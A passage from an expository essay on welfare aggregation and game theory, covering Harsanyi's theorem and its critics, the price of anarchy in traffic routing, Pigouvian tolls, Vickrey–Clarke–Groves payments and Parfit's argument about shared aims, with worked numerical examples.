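Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use this kind of conflict to defend Harsanyi. They assume that an observer ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, as Bentham would have, and can extend her ranking to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's premises. They prove, under some technical conditions, that people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must then rise in proportion to their welfare. Anyone else who accepts the premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare. This answers Sen if the observer can extend her ranking in this way. But if Ann and Bob are cautious about their welfare, she can't, and the utilitarian has to give up one of the premises.

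Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Sen's question may have no answer. Suppose some people are moving cubic boxes, and one of them asks whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. They all know which boxes are bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "welfare" was probably like this before decision theory. People could say which of two lives went better, but the meaning of the word didn't determine how much better. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to make it precise by using gambles, much as physicists after Einstein could decide whether "mass" would mean rest mass or relativistic mass. She faults him only for not saying that he was doing this. She accepts that his theorems establish at most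 a weighted sum.

This is a good reply if we have no other way of measuring differences in welfare. But Greaves herself treats it as a platitude that $100 usually does more for someone in poverty than for someone well off, and the more judgements like this we can make, the less we have to stipulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method in which people rank changes as well as outcomes. If it is as good for the woman from the first section to go from home to the mountains as to go from the mountains to the sea, then the mountains are halfway between the other two, whereas her preferences between gambles put them at 0.7. Someone who could rank changes consistently would have a scale that didn't depend on gambles, and could sensibly ask whether Harsanyi's scale matched it, but it isn't clear that many people could rank changes consistently.

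If Greaves is right, utilitarianism is also a weaker claim than it seemed. The prioritarian who prefers 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 can accept Harsanyi's sum, as long as he thinks people should be just as cautious about risks to their own welfare. He and the utilitarian would then agree about every choice and differ only over which numbers to call welfare.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. This is reasonable for coins and roulette wheels, but people disagree about the chances of a drought or a war. Leonard Savage extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to such cases in 1954. He showed that if someone's choices meet certain conditions, we can infer from them both a utility function and the probabilities she assigns to events.

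Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the aggregation theorem fails in Savage's framework. Suppose that two people and an observer all meet Savage's conditions, that the observer respects the Pareto principle, and that the two people agree on how to rank at least one pair of prospects. If the two people have different utility functions, they must then have the same beliefs. Most people differ in both utilities and beliefs, so no observer can meet all the conditions for them.

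A bet adapted from an example in Mongin and Pivato illustrates the problem. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. They can bet on it, but the winner gains 20 units of utility and the loser loses 25, perhaps because someone charges a fee for arranging the bet.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | +20 | −25 | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = +2 |
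| **Bob** | −25 | +20 | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = +2 |
| **Total** | −5 | −5 | |

Ann and Bob both want to bet, so the bet is an improvement by the Pareto principle. But the total falls by 5 whether or not it rains, so an observer who cares about the total should oppose the bet, however likely she thinks rain is. Ann and Bob agree to bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity".

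One response is to apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and let the observer use her own probabilities for everything else. This would stop the bet. Many economists find this approach natural because beliefs can be mistaken and tastes can't. The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that no outcome is ever final. We can treat winning the bet as an outcome, but what the winnings will do for Ann is uncertain, and she and Bob may disagree about that too. They show that an observer's preference between the same two options can keep reversing as she describes outcomes in more detail.

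In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise that applies the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The observer then adds people's utilities for outcomes, and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. But averaging can give very misleading probabilities when people have different information. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three possibilities. Ann then learns that the third is false, and Bob learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second possibility about 4%, so the average does as well. But an observer who combined their information would know that the second possibility must be true.

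### The sum, the minimum and the product

A welfare function is any rule that turns everyone's utilities into one collective score. Besides the sum, the best known are the minimum, which is the utility of whoever has least, and the product of everyone's utilities. Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, with each player's utility measured from what she would get if the bargaining failed. Anyone who trains a group of learning agents to be fair has to choose among rules like these.

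To compare the rules, suppose Ann and Bob divide 12 hours with a physiotherapist. Each hour is worth 2 units of utility to Ann and 1 to Bob, and someone who gets no hours has a utility of 0. The last two columns give the hours each rule would assign if we multiplied Bob's utilities by 10 or added 6 to them.

| Rule | Hours (Ann, Bob) | Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Total | Hours if Bob's utilities × 10 | Hours if Bob's utilities + 6 |
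|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12, 0 | 24, 0 | 24 | 0, 12 | 12, 0 |
| Minimum | 4, 8 | 8, 8 | 16 | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |
| Product | 6, 6 | 12, 6 | 18 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |

The rules need different information. The sum depends on how Ann's unit compares with Bob's, so multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 gives him all 12 hours, but adding 6 makes no difference. The minimum depends on who is worse off, and both changes affect that. Only the product picks the same division after the multiplication, because every product goes up tenfold. But it depends on where each person's zero is. In bargaining, the natural zero is what each person gets without an agreement. Adding 6 to Bob's utilities would raise that too, so the six-six split would still be best. A utilitarian deciding how to share out medical care may find it harder to say where zero should be.

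Maximising the sum is harsh on Bob, who gets no treatment because Ann benefits more from each hour. This is an old objection to utilitarianism as a theory of distribution. Utilitarians usually reply that in real life the benefit of each further hour falls, so spreading the hours out gives a higher sum. This only partly meets the objection. If Ann's utility were twice the square root of her hours and Bob's were the square root of his, maximising the sum would give Bob 2.4 hours instead of none, but Ann would still get four times as much. If Bob benefits less because his illness is more serious, then he gets less treatment because of how ill he is.

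Bob does much better under the minimum, but it can require a large loss for a small gain. Suppose he gets only 0.1 units from each hour. Splitting the time evenly would give Ann 12 units and Bob 0.6. Making the smaller utility as large as possible means giving Bob nearly eleven and a half of the 12 hours, which leaves each of them with about 1.1 units. Ann loses almost 11 units so that Bob can gain about half a unit. A follower of Rawls might accept this if Bob's life were otherwise very bad, but few people would accept it when only a sore shoulder is at stake.

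Maximizing the product of utilities leaves no one at zero if that can be avoided. A change increases the product whenever one person's utility rises by a larger factor than the other's falls. In this example, the product is highest when each person gets six hours, however much more Ann benefits from an hour than Bob does. That split is sensible if we can't compare their benefits, but if we know that an hour would save Ann from a lifetime of pain and Bob from a mild ache, we would be ignoring that difference by choosing it.

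The minimum and the product also conflict with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets all 12 hours. Ann's expected utility is 12 and Bob's is 6, the same as with the even split, so both are indifferent between the coin and the split. By the Pareto principle, the observer should be indifferent too. If she scores the coin by averaging the scores of its two outcomes, the sum gives 18 for both the coin and the split. The minimum gives the split 6 and the coin 0, and the product gives the split 72 and the coin 0. Someone who prefers these two rules could say the coin is worse because it is certain to leave one person with nothing. That person would have to reject either the Pareto principle for gambles or the expected-utility rule for the observer, and may be quite willing to.

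Maximising the product of people's utilities, if these are positive, is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so it also amounts to adding a separate number for each person. Harsanyi also endorsed an argument for adding that doesn't use gambles, based on a theorem that Marcus Fleming published in 1952. Its main premise is that if two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, it follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a sum of numbers, one for each person. Ranking by the product also satisfies this premise, so the argument doesn't show that the numbers to add are the utilities themselves rather than, for example, their logarithms.

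### Ways to fix a scale

The most common unit for adding utilities is money. We ask how much each person would pay for an outcome, or want in compensation for it, and add up the amounts. Everybody can use the same unit, and people's purchases give some evidence of what they would pay. But a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If a rich friend would pay £100 for an opera ticket and a poor friend would pay £20, the total is higher when the rich friend gets it, though the poor friend may love opera far more and need the rest of her money for rent.

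A second method sets each person's worst available outcome to 0 and best to 1. It uses no information about wealth, and multiplying someone's utilities by 10 no longer affects the total, because the normalisation undoes it. But it assumes everybody has the same amount at stake. Suppose the woman from the first section and her brother must take a holiday together, and she prefers the sea while he prefers the mountains. If those are the only options, each holiday gives one sibling 1 and the other 0, so the two holidays tie even if she longs for the sea and he hardly cares.

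The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose they could stay at home too, which both like least. She then puts the mountains at 0.7. If he puts the sea at 0.9, the sea scores 1.9 and the mountains 1.7, so they go to the sea, even though neither has changed their mind about the sea or the mountains.

Health economists have tried to measure welfare more directly. In the time trade-off method, if someone thinks two years with chronic back pain are as good as one healthy year, a year with back pain counts as half a healthy year. This assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its years, but people may value their tenth extra year less than their first. The person trade-off method asks how many people we would have to help in one way to match helping one person in another way. The answers can be added across people only because the method assumes that adding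 is right. In the nineteenth century, Francis Edgeworth suggested counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. If these all count equally, someone who notices finer differences gains more welfare from the same pay rise, so maximising the sum favours her.

The simplest method is to add up whatever numbers we have, such as points in a game or scores on a questionnaire, giving everyone a weight of 1. This implicitly makes interpersonal comparisons, though people often regard it as neutral. Suppose Ann and Bob rate each proposal for a new office from 1 to 10, and the proposal with the most points wins. If Ann uses the whole scale while Bob stays between 5 and 7, Ann will get her way in most of their disagreements.

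## What is lost when each player maximises its own gain, and how payments can recover it

Traffic is a convenient example for measuring the loss from selfish choices, because each driver's loss is in minutes, which we can add up without much argument. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about the problem in 1920. Two roads connect two towns. One is long but so wide that the trip always takes an hour. The other is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so half an hour with half the traffic and an hour with all of it.

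Each driver wants to save her own time. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster unless everybody is on it. So everybody takes it, and everybody spends an hour. If a share x took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers would then save 30 minutes and the other half would lose nothing. But this split isn't a Nash equilibrium, since anyone on the wide road could cut her trip from an hour to about half an hour by switching.

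A driver who joins the narrow road considers the x hours she will spend on it but ignores the delay she causes. She slows each of the others on it very slightly, and these delays add up to another x hours. Her choice therefore adds 2x hours to the group's total travel time. When half the traffic is on the narrow road, this equals the hour she would spend on the wide one. Beyond that point, she adds more to the total by taking the narrow road than by taking the wide one.

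The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001. When players receive payoffs instead of costs, we divide the best total by the equilibrium total, so a larger number still means a larger loss. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section has a price of anarchy of 6/2 = 3.

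A related ratio, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the game where each player gets 10 if both choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second, the price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1, so the players lose nothing if they can settle on the better equilibrium.

### How bad it can get

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that no network does worse than Pigou's example, however many roads and destinations it has, as long as the delay on each road has the form ax + b, with a and b not negative. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) still gives 4/3 as the exact limit for such delays.

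The proof is short. Let x be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and y the traffic on it in the best assignment. At equilibrium, no driver would save time by moving to the route she has in the best assignment. Adding this up over all drivers, the equilibrium total C is no more than the sum of y(ax + b) over all roads, which is the time they would spend on their best-assignment routes at the present delays. For each road,

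y(ax + b) = y(ay + b) + ay(x − y)

The first term on the right, summed over all roads, is the best total, B. The second term is at most ax²/4, because y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x. This is at most a quarter of the time that drivers spend on the road at equilibrium. So C is at most B + C/4, and therefore at most 4B/3.

Roughgarden later showed that arguments of this kind work even when the players haven't reached an equilibrium. For example, the limit of 4/3 also applies to the average over time if drivers keep changing routes, provided none of them would have done better by sticking to a single route. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, considers Roughgarden's result the most useful in the area for anyone who deploys learning programs.

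The proof assumes that no driver alone can affect the delays. With a few large players, such as haulage firms, the limit for linear delays is 5/2. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, credits this result to both Awerbuch and colleagues and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, even find that the limit rises if the players care partly about the total delay.

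Three companies are enough to reach a ratio of 5/2. Each owns a press and a lathe, and a job takes as many hours on a machine as there are companies using it. A company can run its job on its own two machines, or on the other two companies' presses and the next company's lathe (company 1 comes after company 3). If all three use their own machines, each needs 2 hours, for a total of 6. If all three send their jobs out, each press has two users and each lathe has one, so each company needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 hours. The total is then 15, which is 5/2 times 6. Yet no company gains by switching back to its own machines alone, because its press would then have three users and its lathe two, and it would still need 3 + 2 = 5 hours.

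The limits also rise when delays are steeper. For many small drivers, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives exact formulas that come to about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones. The limit is about 2.15 for delays that grow with the fourth power, a common model of road traffic. Pigou's example shows why if the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead. Everyone still takes it and needs an hour. But if only 79% of drivers took it, they would need less than six minutes, and the average over both roads would fall to about 17 minutes. The ratio is then 3.5, and it grows without bound as the power rises. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) adds that such extreme cases usually need carefully tuned traffic and delays.

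If the delays can take any form, the ratio has no limit, because such games can reproduce the prisoner's dilemma, as Bilò notes. Suppose we lower the payoffs for mutual defection in the first section's version from 1 to 0.01. Each player still does better by defecting, since 0.01 is more than 0, but the ratio rises to 6/0.02 = 300. The ratio has a limit only if we restrict how much a player can harm others for a small gain of its own.

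The ratio also depends on where we put zero. If we add 100 to every payoff in the original prisoner's dilemma, the players face the same choices, but the ratio falls from 3 to 206/202, or about 1.02. So for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose zero is arbitrary, the ratio means nothing until someone picks a zero. Even when we measure travel time in minutes, the ratio depends on which parts of the trip the modeller includes. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which all drivers first use the same access road. If drivers spend an hour on such a road before reaching Pigou's two roads, the ratio drops from 4/3 to 2/1.75, or about 1.14, although they still waste 15 minutes on average. The difference between the two totals is often easier to interpret than the ratio.

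### Games and markets without waste

In a constant-sum game, such as poker played for money among friends, the payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. Selfish play therefore can't reduce the total, even though these are the games in which two players' interests are most directly opposed.

At the other extreme are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff as each other in any given outcome. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no other outcome would give any player more. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the price of anarchy may be large. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, for example, players who expect each other to choose the second option will choose it too.

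Economists have a well-known argument that self-interested people in competitive markets waste nothing, in the Pareto sense. It assumes that everything people care about has a price, that nobody is big enough to influence prices, and that everyone would like a little more of something. Suppose some other distribution of the available goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as what they have now, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new distribution would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both consist of the same goods at the same prices.

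A market outcome can be Pareto efficient and still have less total welfare than another outcome. If Ann owns 16 loaves of bread and Bob owns nothing, Bob has nothing to trade, and the outcome is Pareto efficient because any loaf for Bob must come from Ann. If each person's welfare is the square root of the number of loaves they have, total welfare is 4, whereas it would be about 5.7 if they had eight loaves each. Under standard conditions, we can describe a market outcome as maximising a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights depend on what people own at the start, and Bob's weight is zero because he owns nothing.

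Pigou's drivers don't even reach a Pareto efficient outcome, since half of them could save half an hour without delaying the others. The assumption that everything has a price doesn't hold here, because each driver on the narrow road slows the others down and pays them nothing for it.

### Measuring the loss on real roads

To measure how much time drivers waste in practice, researchers have to compare how long their trips take with how long the same trips would take if somebody coordinated them. They can never observe the coordinated time, so they have to compute it from a model or put a bound on it.

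Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common on 246 stretches of Boston's main roads. They took the roads' lengths and numbers of lanes from Google Maps and assumed that delays rise with the tenth power of traffic, a figure from earlier measurements. They then computed total travel time at equilibrium and under the best assignment. The ratio of the two was highest, at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour, which they consider a realistic volume. The same method gave ratios of up to 1.24 for a trip across London and up to 1.28 for one in New York.

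These figures are far below the 3.5 that tenth-power delays allow in the worst case. They are still peaks, because Youn and colleagues report the loss at the traffic volume where it is greatest. They also describe trips between a single origin and destination, whereas traffic in a real city has many of both. Youn and colleagues write that Boston's drivers waste 30% of their travel time, but a trip that takes 30% longer than necessary wastes about 23% of the time it takes. The exact figures need some care because *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) cites an erratum to the study.

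In the same model, closing some roads would also speed up traffic, an effect known as Braess's paradox. For example, two routes lead to the same town. Each has a narrow stretch that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, and a wide stretch that always takes an hour, but in opposite order. Half the drivers choose each route, and everyone needs an hour and a half. The city then builds a very fast link between the midpoints, so that drivers can use both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Since a narrow stretch is never slower than a wide one, everyone does this, and everyone needs two hours. In their networks, Youn and colleagues found six roads in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York whose closure would speed up traffic. A planner who assigned all the routes would never be worse off with an extra road, because she could leave it empty.

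Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from actual trips instead in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* Students in Singapore wore sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds, and the cleaned data covered 15,875 of them. The researchers divided the students' total travel time to school by the total that Google Directions gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with its times for light traffic. It was about 1 for students on public transport, while for those in cars it was 1.40 with the heavy-traffic times and 1.94 with the light-traffic times.

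Google's heavy-traffic times, however, show how fast one car could go while everybody else drives as usual, not how fast all could go if they coordinated, so the lower figures mostly reflect students who missed their own fastest route. The light-traffic figures are more useful as a ceiling on what coordination could save, because it can hardly make drivers faster than they would be on nearly empty roads. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), compared actual times with the time each student would need with the network to herself, and found a ratio of 1.34. Even perfect coordination could therefore have saved these students at most about a quarter of their travel time. The journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), likewise gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy without a model of the roads.

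Some of the waste has causes other than selfishness. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means. Those who weren't the fastest typically took 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. In an exact equilibrium, students like these would take equally long, so a student who took much longer had probably not found the best route, or cared about something besides speed.

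Other work also points to modest savings. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which near-optimal routing reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, a saving of one to three minutes per driver.

Monnot and colleagues point out that a city's price of anarchy can be close to 1 even when its roads are so congested that people might as well walk. Wang and colleagues summarise studies in which the ratio rises and falls as traffic grows, stays far below the worst case, and returns to 1 when the roads are heavily congested. Pigou's roads show a similar pattern. With half the original number of cars, everyone takes the narrow road, which is also the best assignment, so the ratio is 1. With the original number it is 4/3. With ten times as many, most drivers take the wide road whether they choose for themselves or are assigned to the best routes, and the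 ratio is 10/9.75, or about 1.03.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Pigou's remedy was to charge people for the harm they do to others. Assume for now that every driver values an hour at £10. At the best split, one more driver on the narrow road delays the others by a total of half an hour, so the toll on that road should be £5. A driver then compares £10 of time on the wide road with £10 · x of time plus £5 on the narrow one. These are equal at x = 1/2, the split with the lowest total travel time. Drivers are still selfish, but because each pays for the delay she causes, the choice that is cheapest for her is also best for the group.

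Yet the drivers have gained nothing so far. Before the toll, everyone lost an hour, worth £10. Now those on the wide road still lose £10 of time, and those on the narrow road lose £5 of time and pay £5. All the savings go to whoever collects the toll. If the city divides the revenue equally, every driver gets £2.50 back and the trip costs each of them £7.50, the equivalent of 45 minutes. The refund must not depend on the route, or it would cancel the toll. Youn and colleagues likewise warn that tolls in their road model don't lower drivers' costs unless the money is returned to them.

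Charges can improve the outcome somewhat even if nobody gets the money back. In Pigou's case, a very high charge that applies only when more than half the traffic is on the narrow road would produce the best split without anyone paying it. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* studies added costs of this general kind and counts them as real losses. For two parallel roads with linear delays, its basic scheme lowers the worst-case ratio from 4/3 to 5/4, and its best scheme to about 1.19.

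To set the £5 toll, the city had to know how delays depend on traffic and how much drivers value an hour. It can measure the delays. But an hour may be worth £30 to a plumber on her way to a flooded house and £5 to someone on holiday, and if the city asks them, both have reason to exaggerate.

### Payments that make honesty the best choice

Suppose a town has one market stall to let for the day. It is worth £10 to Ann, £7 to Bob and £4 to Carol, and each value is known only to that person. Total welfare is highest if Ann gets the stall. If the town gives it free to whoever names the highest value, all three will exaggerate. If the winner has to pay what she bid, Ann will bid less than £10 so that she gains from winning, and she may lose to Bob if she underestimates his bid.

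In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. If everybody bids honestly, Ann gets the stall for £7 and gains £3. The largest possible total is £10 with her and £7 without her, when Bob would get the stall, so her gain equals what her presence adds to the total.

Bidding honestly is Ann's best choice whatever the others do, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If the highest other bid is £7, any bid above £7 wins her the stall at £7 and gains her £3, while any bid below £7 gains her nothing. If the highest other bid is £12, an honest bid loses, and she could win only by paying £12 for something worth £10 to her. She wants to win exactly when the price is below £10, and bidding £10 ensures this even if she knows nothing about Bob and Carol.

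Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the 1970s to any choice that affects several people. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, everyone reports what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the organiser picks the outcome with the largest reported total. Each person then pays

(the best total the others could have without her) − (the total the others get in the chosen outcome)

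which is the loss that her presence causes them. What she keeps is the value of the outcome to her, minus this payment. If we write that out and rearrange it, her gain is

(her own value + the others' total in the chosen outcome) − (the best total the others could have without her)

The first bracket is the sum of her own true value and the values the others report. The second doesn't depend on her report, so she can affect her gain only by influencing which outcome the organiser picks, and she wants the one that makes the first bracket as large as possible. If she reports honestly, the organiser picks that outcome. A false report can at best lead to the same one. The payments have made her gain equal to the total minus a constant, so a person who cares only about her own gain wants the largest total. Engineers use the same subtraction in rewards for groups of learning agents.

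With more than one item, the payment is no longer simply the next-highest bid. In an example adapted from Garrido-Merchán, three people bid for two market stalls. Ann values the corner stall at £6, Bob values the middle stall at £5, and neither has any use for the other stall. Carol would pay £9 for both but nothing for just one. The total value is highest, at £11, when Ann and Bob each get the stall they want.

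| | Best total for the others without this person | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Bob** | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Carol** | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Ann pays £4 for the corner stall, even though nobody else wants it on its own. Without her, Carol would have had both stalls, which would be worth £9 to her, £4 more than the £5 that Bob now gets. Ann and Bob each keep £2, which is the amount each of them adds to the total.

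The method is hard to carry out when there are many items. With 20 stalls, a trader might have to value more than a million combinations, and a computer can take a very long time to find the best allocation.

### Budgets that don't balance

The payments lead people to report their values honestly, but the total need not match the cost of what they buy. Suppose two flatmates are considering a £100 boiler that is worth £80 to Ann and £70 to Bob. They should buy it, because it is worth £150 to them together, though neither would buy it alone. Each pays the price minus what the boiler is worth to the other, so Ann pays £30 and Bob pays £20. Somebody else has to find the remaining £50. If they instead split the bill evenly after reporting their values, each would gain from the purchase and would have a reason to exaggerate to secure it.

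In other cases the payments leave a surplus. Suppose the three traders are siblings who have inherited a painting worth £10 to Ann, £7 to Bob and £4 to Carol. Ann gets it and pays £7, but there is no seller to receive the money. If she pays it to Bob and Carol, Bob will want to bid just under £10 instead of £7 so that she pays more. The siblings can safely share out part of the £7 by refunding each of them a third of the lower of the other two bids. Ann and Bob then get £1.33 each and Carol gets £2.33. Nobody can change their own refund, so bidding honestly is still best. But the refunds total only £5, and the family has to give the remaining £2 to an outsider.

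When one person sells to another, the problem is more serious. Suppose a piano is worth £40 to its owner and £60 to a buyer, and each knows only their own figure. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the buyer and seller must each gain the full £20 that the trade adds to total welfare. The buyer therefore pays £40 and the seller receives £60, and an outsider has to provide the missing £20.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what any rule can achieve when buyer and seller each know only their own value and it isn't certain in advance which of them values the item more. No rule can then ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, keep both willing to take part, and need no outside money. This holds even if the rule has to make honesty best only when the other person is honest too. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between £0 and £100,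 the best rule without a subsidy lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least £25 higher than the seller's. On average this achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%.

So payments can recover most of the loss in this case, but not all. The theorem also means that people can't be relied on to reach the best outcome by bargaining on their own. An owner who pretends her piano is worth £55 to her may get a better price, but she will sometimes drive away a buyer who would have paid £50.

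### Collusion and the organiser's own gain

Honesty is the best choice for each person acting alone, but not always for a group that can secretly agree on its bids. In the auction for a single stall, Ann could pay Bob £1 to bid nothing. The price would fall from £7 to £4, saving her £3. The stall would still go to the person who values it most, and only the town would lose.

With two stalls, collusion can destroy most of the total value. Suppose Ann and Bob each want one stall, worth only £1 to them, while the pair is still worth £9 to Carol. Ann and Bob agree to bid £10 each. Their reported total of £20 beats Carol's £9, so they get the stalls. Without Ann, the others' best reported total would be Bob's £10, which he gets anyway, so she pays nothing. Bob pays nothing for the same reason. The stalls now produce £2 of value instead of £9. Neither Ann nor Bob could gain by overbidding alone.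 If only Ann bid £10, she would still win, but she would pay £8 for a stall worth £1 to her.

Everything so far has also assumed that the organiser wants the largest total welfare. A seller who wants the largest revenue will choose different rules. As Garrido-Merchán explains, Myerson showed in 1981 that if bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between £0 and £100, such a seller should refuse any bid below £50, however many bidders there are. With two bidders, this leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time, even if the seller has no use for it. Bidders still do best by bidding their true values, but the seller gives up some total welfare to raise her own revenue.

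### Money as the common scale

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule chooses the outcome for which people are willing to pay the most in total. It can therefore give the opera ticket from the previous section to a rich friend rather than a poor one who would enjoy it more, even when both bid honestly. Asking the friends how much they would enjoy it wouldn't help, because they would have no reason to answer truthfully.

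We can't easily do without the payments. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that use neither money nor chance. If at least three outcomes can win and no single voter always decides, somebody will sometimes do better by voting dishonestly. People need to give up something they value to show how much they want an outcome, and money is usually the only thing that everybody values and can easily transfer.

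Tolls depend on the same comparison. Shilov and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy for two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about distance and money. They measured each traveller's welfare by how far her costs are below the level at which she would stop travelling, then combined the two welfare measures in three ways.

| Toll | Price of anarchy for the sum | For the product | For the minimum |
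|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.055 | 1.134 | 1.143 |
| 4 | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.143 |

The toll makes traffic less efficient by the sum, more efficient by the product, and no different by the minimum. The measures also disagree in a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips. Over part of the range, raising the toll made traffic clearly more efficient by the sum, but by the minimum no toll tested did better than having none. The efficiency ratio compares the equilibrium with the best assignment under the same toll, so a lower ratio doesn't by itself prove that travellers are better off. Even so, a city has to decide how to weigh a business traveller's time against a commuter's money before it can judge whether its toll works.

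## What happens when every player maximises the total

Tolls and payments change what a selfish player gets from each choice. We can also leave the game as it is and suppose the players have a different aim. If both players in the first section's prisoner's dilemma want the largest total, each player's payoff is the sum of their points.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
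| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, the total is 6 when player 1 cooperates and 5 when player 1 defects. If player 2 defects, the total is 5 when player 1 cooperates and 2 when player 1 defects. Cooperation now strictly dominates defection for both players, so they end up with 3 points each without a toll or an enforceable agreement.

The players have to add the points on the same scale. If player 1 uses the original points and player 2 multiplies her own by 10, as in the third section, player 2 will exploit player 1, and both will believe they are maximising the total.

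### Why a shared aim cannot defeat itself

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains why a shared aim makes such a difference. He considers theories that give each person an aim, which she successfully follows when she does the act open to her that best achieves that aim. He calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives them will be worse achieved than if nobody had. The self-interest theory, which tells each person to make her own life go as well as possible, is self-defeating in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people get 1 each if both follow it and 3 each if neither does.

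Utilitarianism can't be self-defeating in this way, because it gives everybody the same aim. If the members of a group together produce the best possible outcome, none of them could have made it better by acting differently, so they must all have followed utilitarianism. Parfit notes that the same reasoning applies to any aim that everybody shares, including one that gives weight to fairness or honesty as well as welfare.

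Parfit points out that altruists can also face a dilemma if they give no weight to their own interests. Suppose Ann and Bob each own a coat that is worth 2 units to its owner and 1 to the other. If each cares only about the other's welfare, each will give their coat away whatever the other does, and both will end up with 1 unit instead of 2. If they both wanted the largest total, they would keep their coats.

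### What one player adds to the total

To maximise the total, a player has to count what her own act adds to it, rather than an equal share of what her group achieves. Parfit shows why with an example in which floodwater has trapped a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of the five could instead save ten other people on her own. If all five go to the platform, her equal share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die whom she could have saved.

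Counting only one's share of a joint benefit can also lead people to contribute too little. In an example from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), a benefit worth 50 units requires at least sixty participants, and anyone who stays out produces 1 unit elsewhere. If fifty-nine others take part, Jones's share would be 50/60 of a unit, which is less than the 1 unit he can produce elsewhere. He therefore stays out, and the group gains 1 unit but loses 50.

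A player should therefore compare the total if she acts with the total if she doesn't, and choose the option with the larger total. If all five rescuers go to the platform, they save a hundred people together, but by this measure none of them adds anything. Regan sees no paradox in this, since the result still depends on what they all do together. But it means that the best act for each player depends on what she expects the others to do.

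### Whiff and Poof

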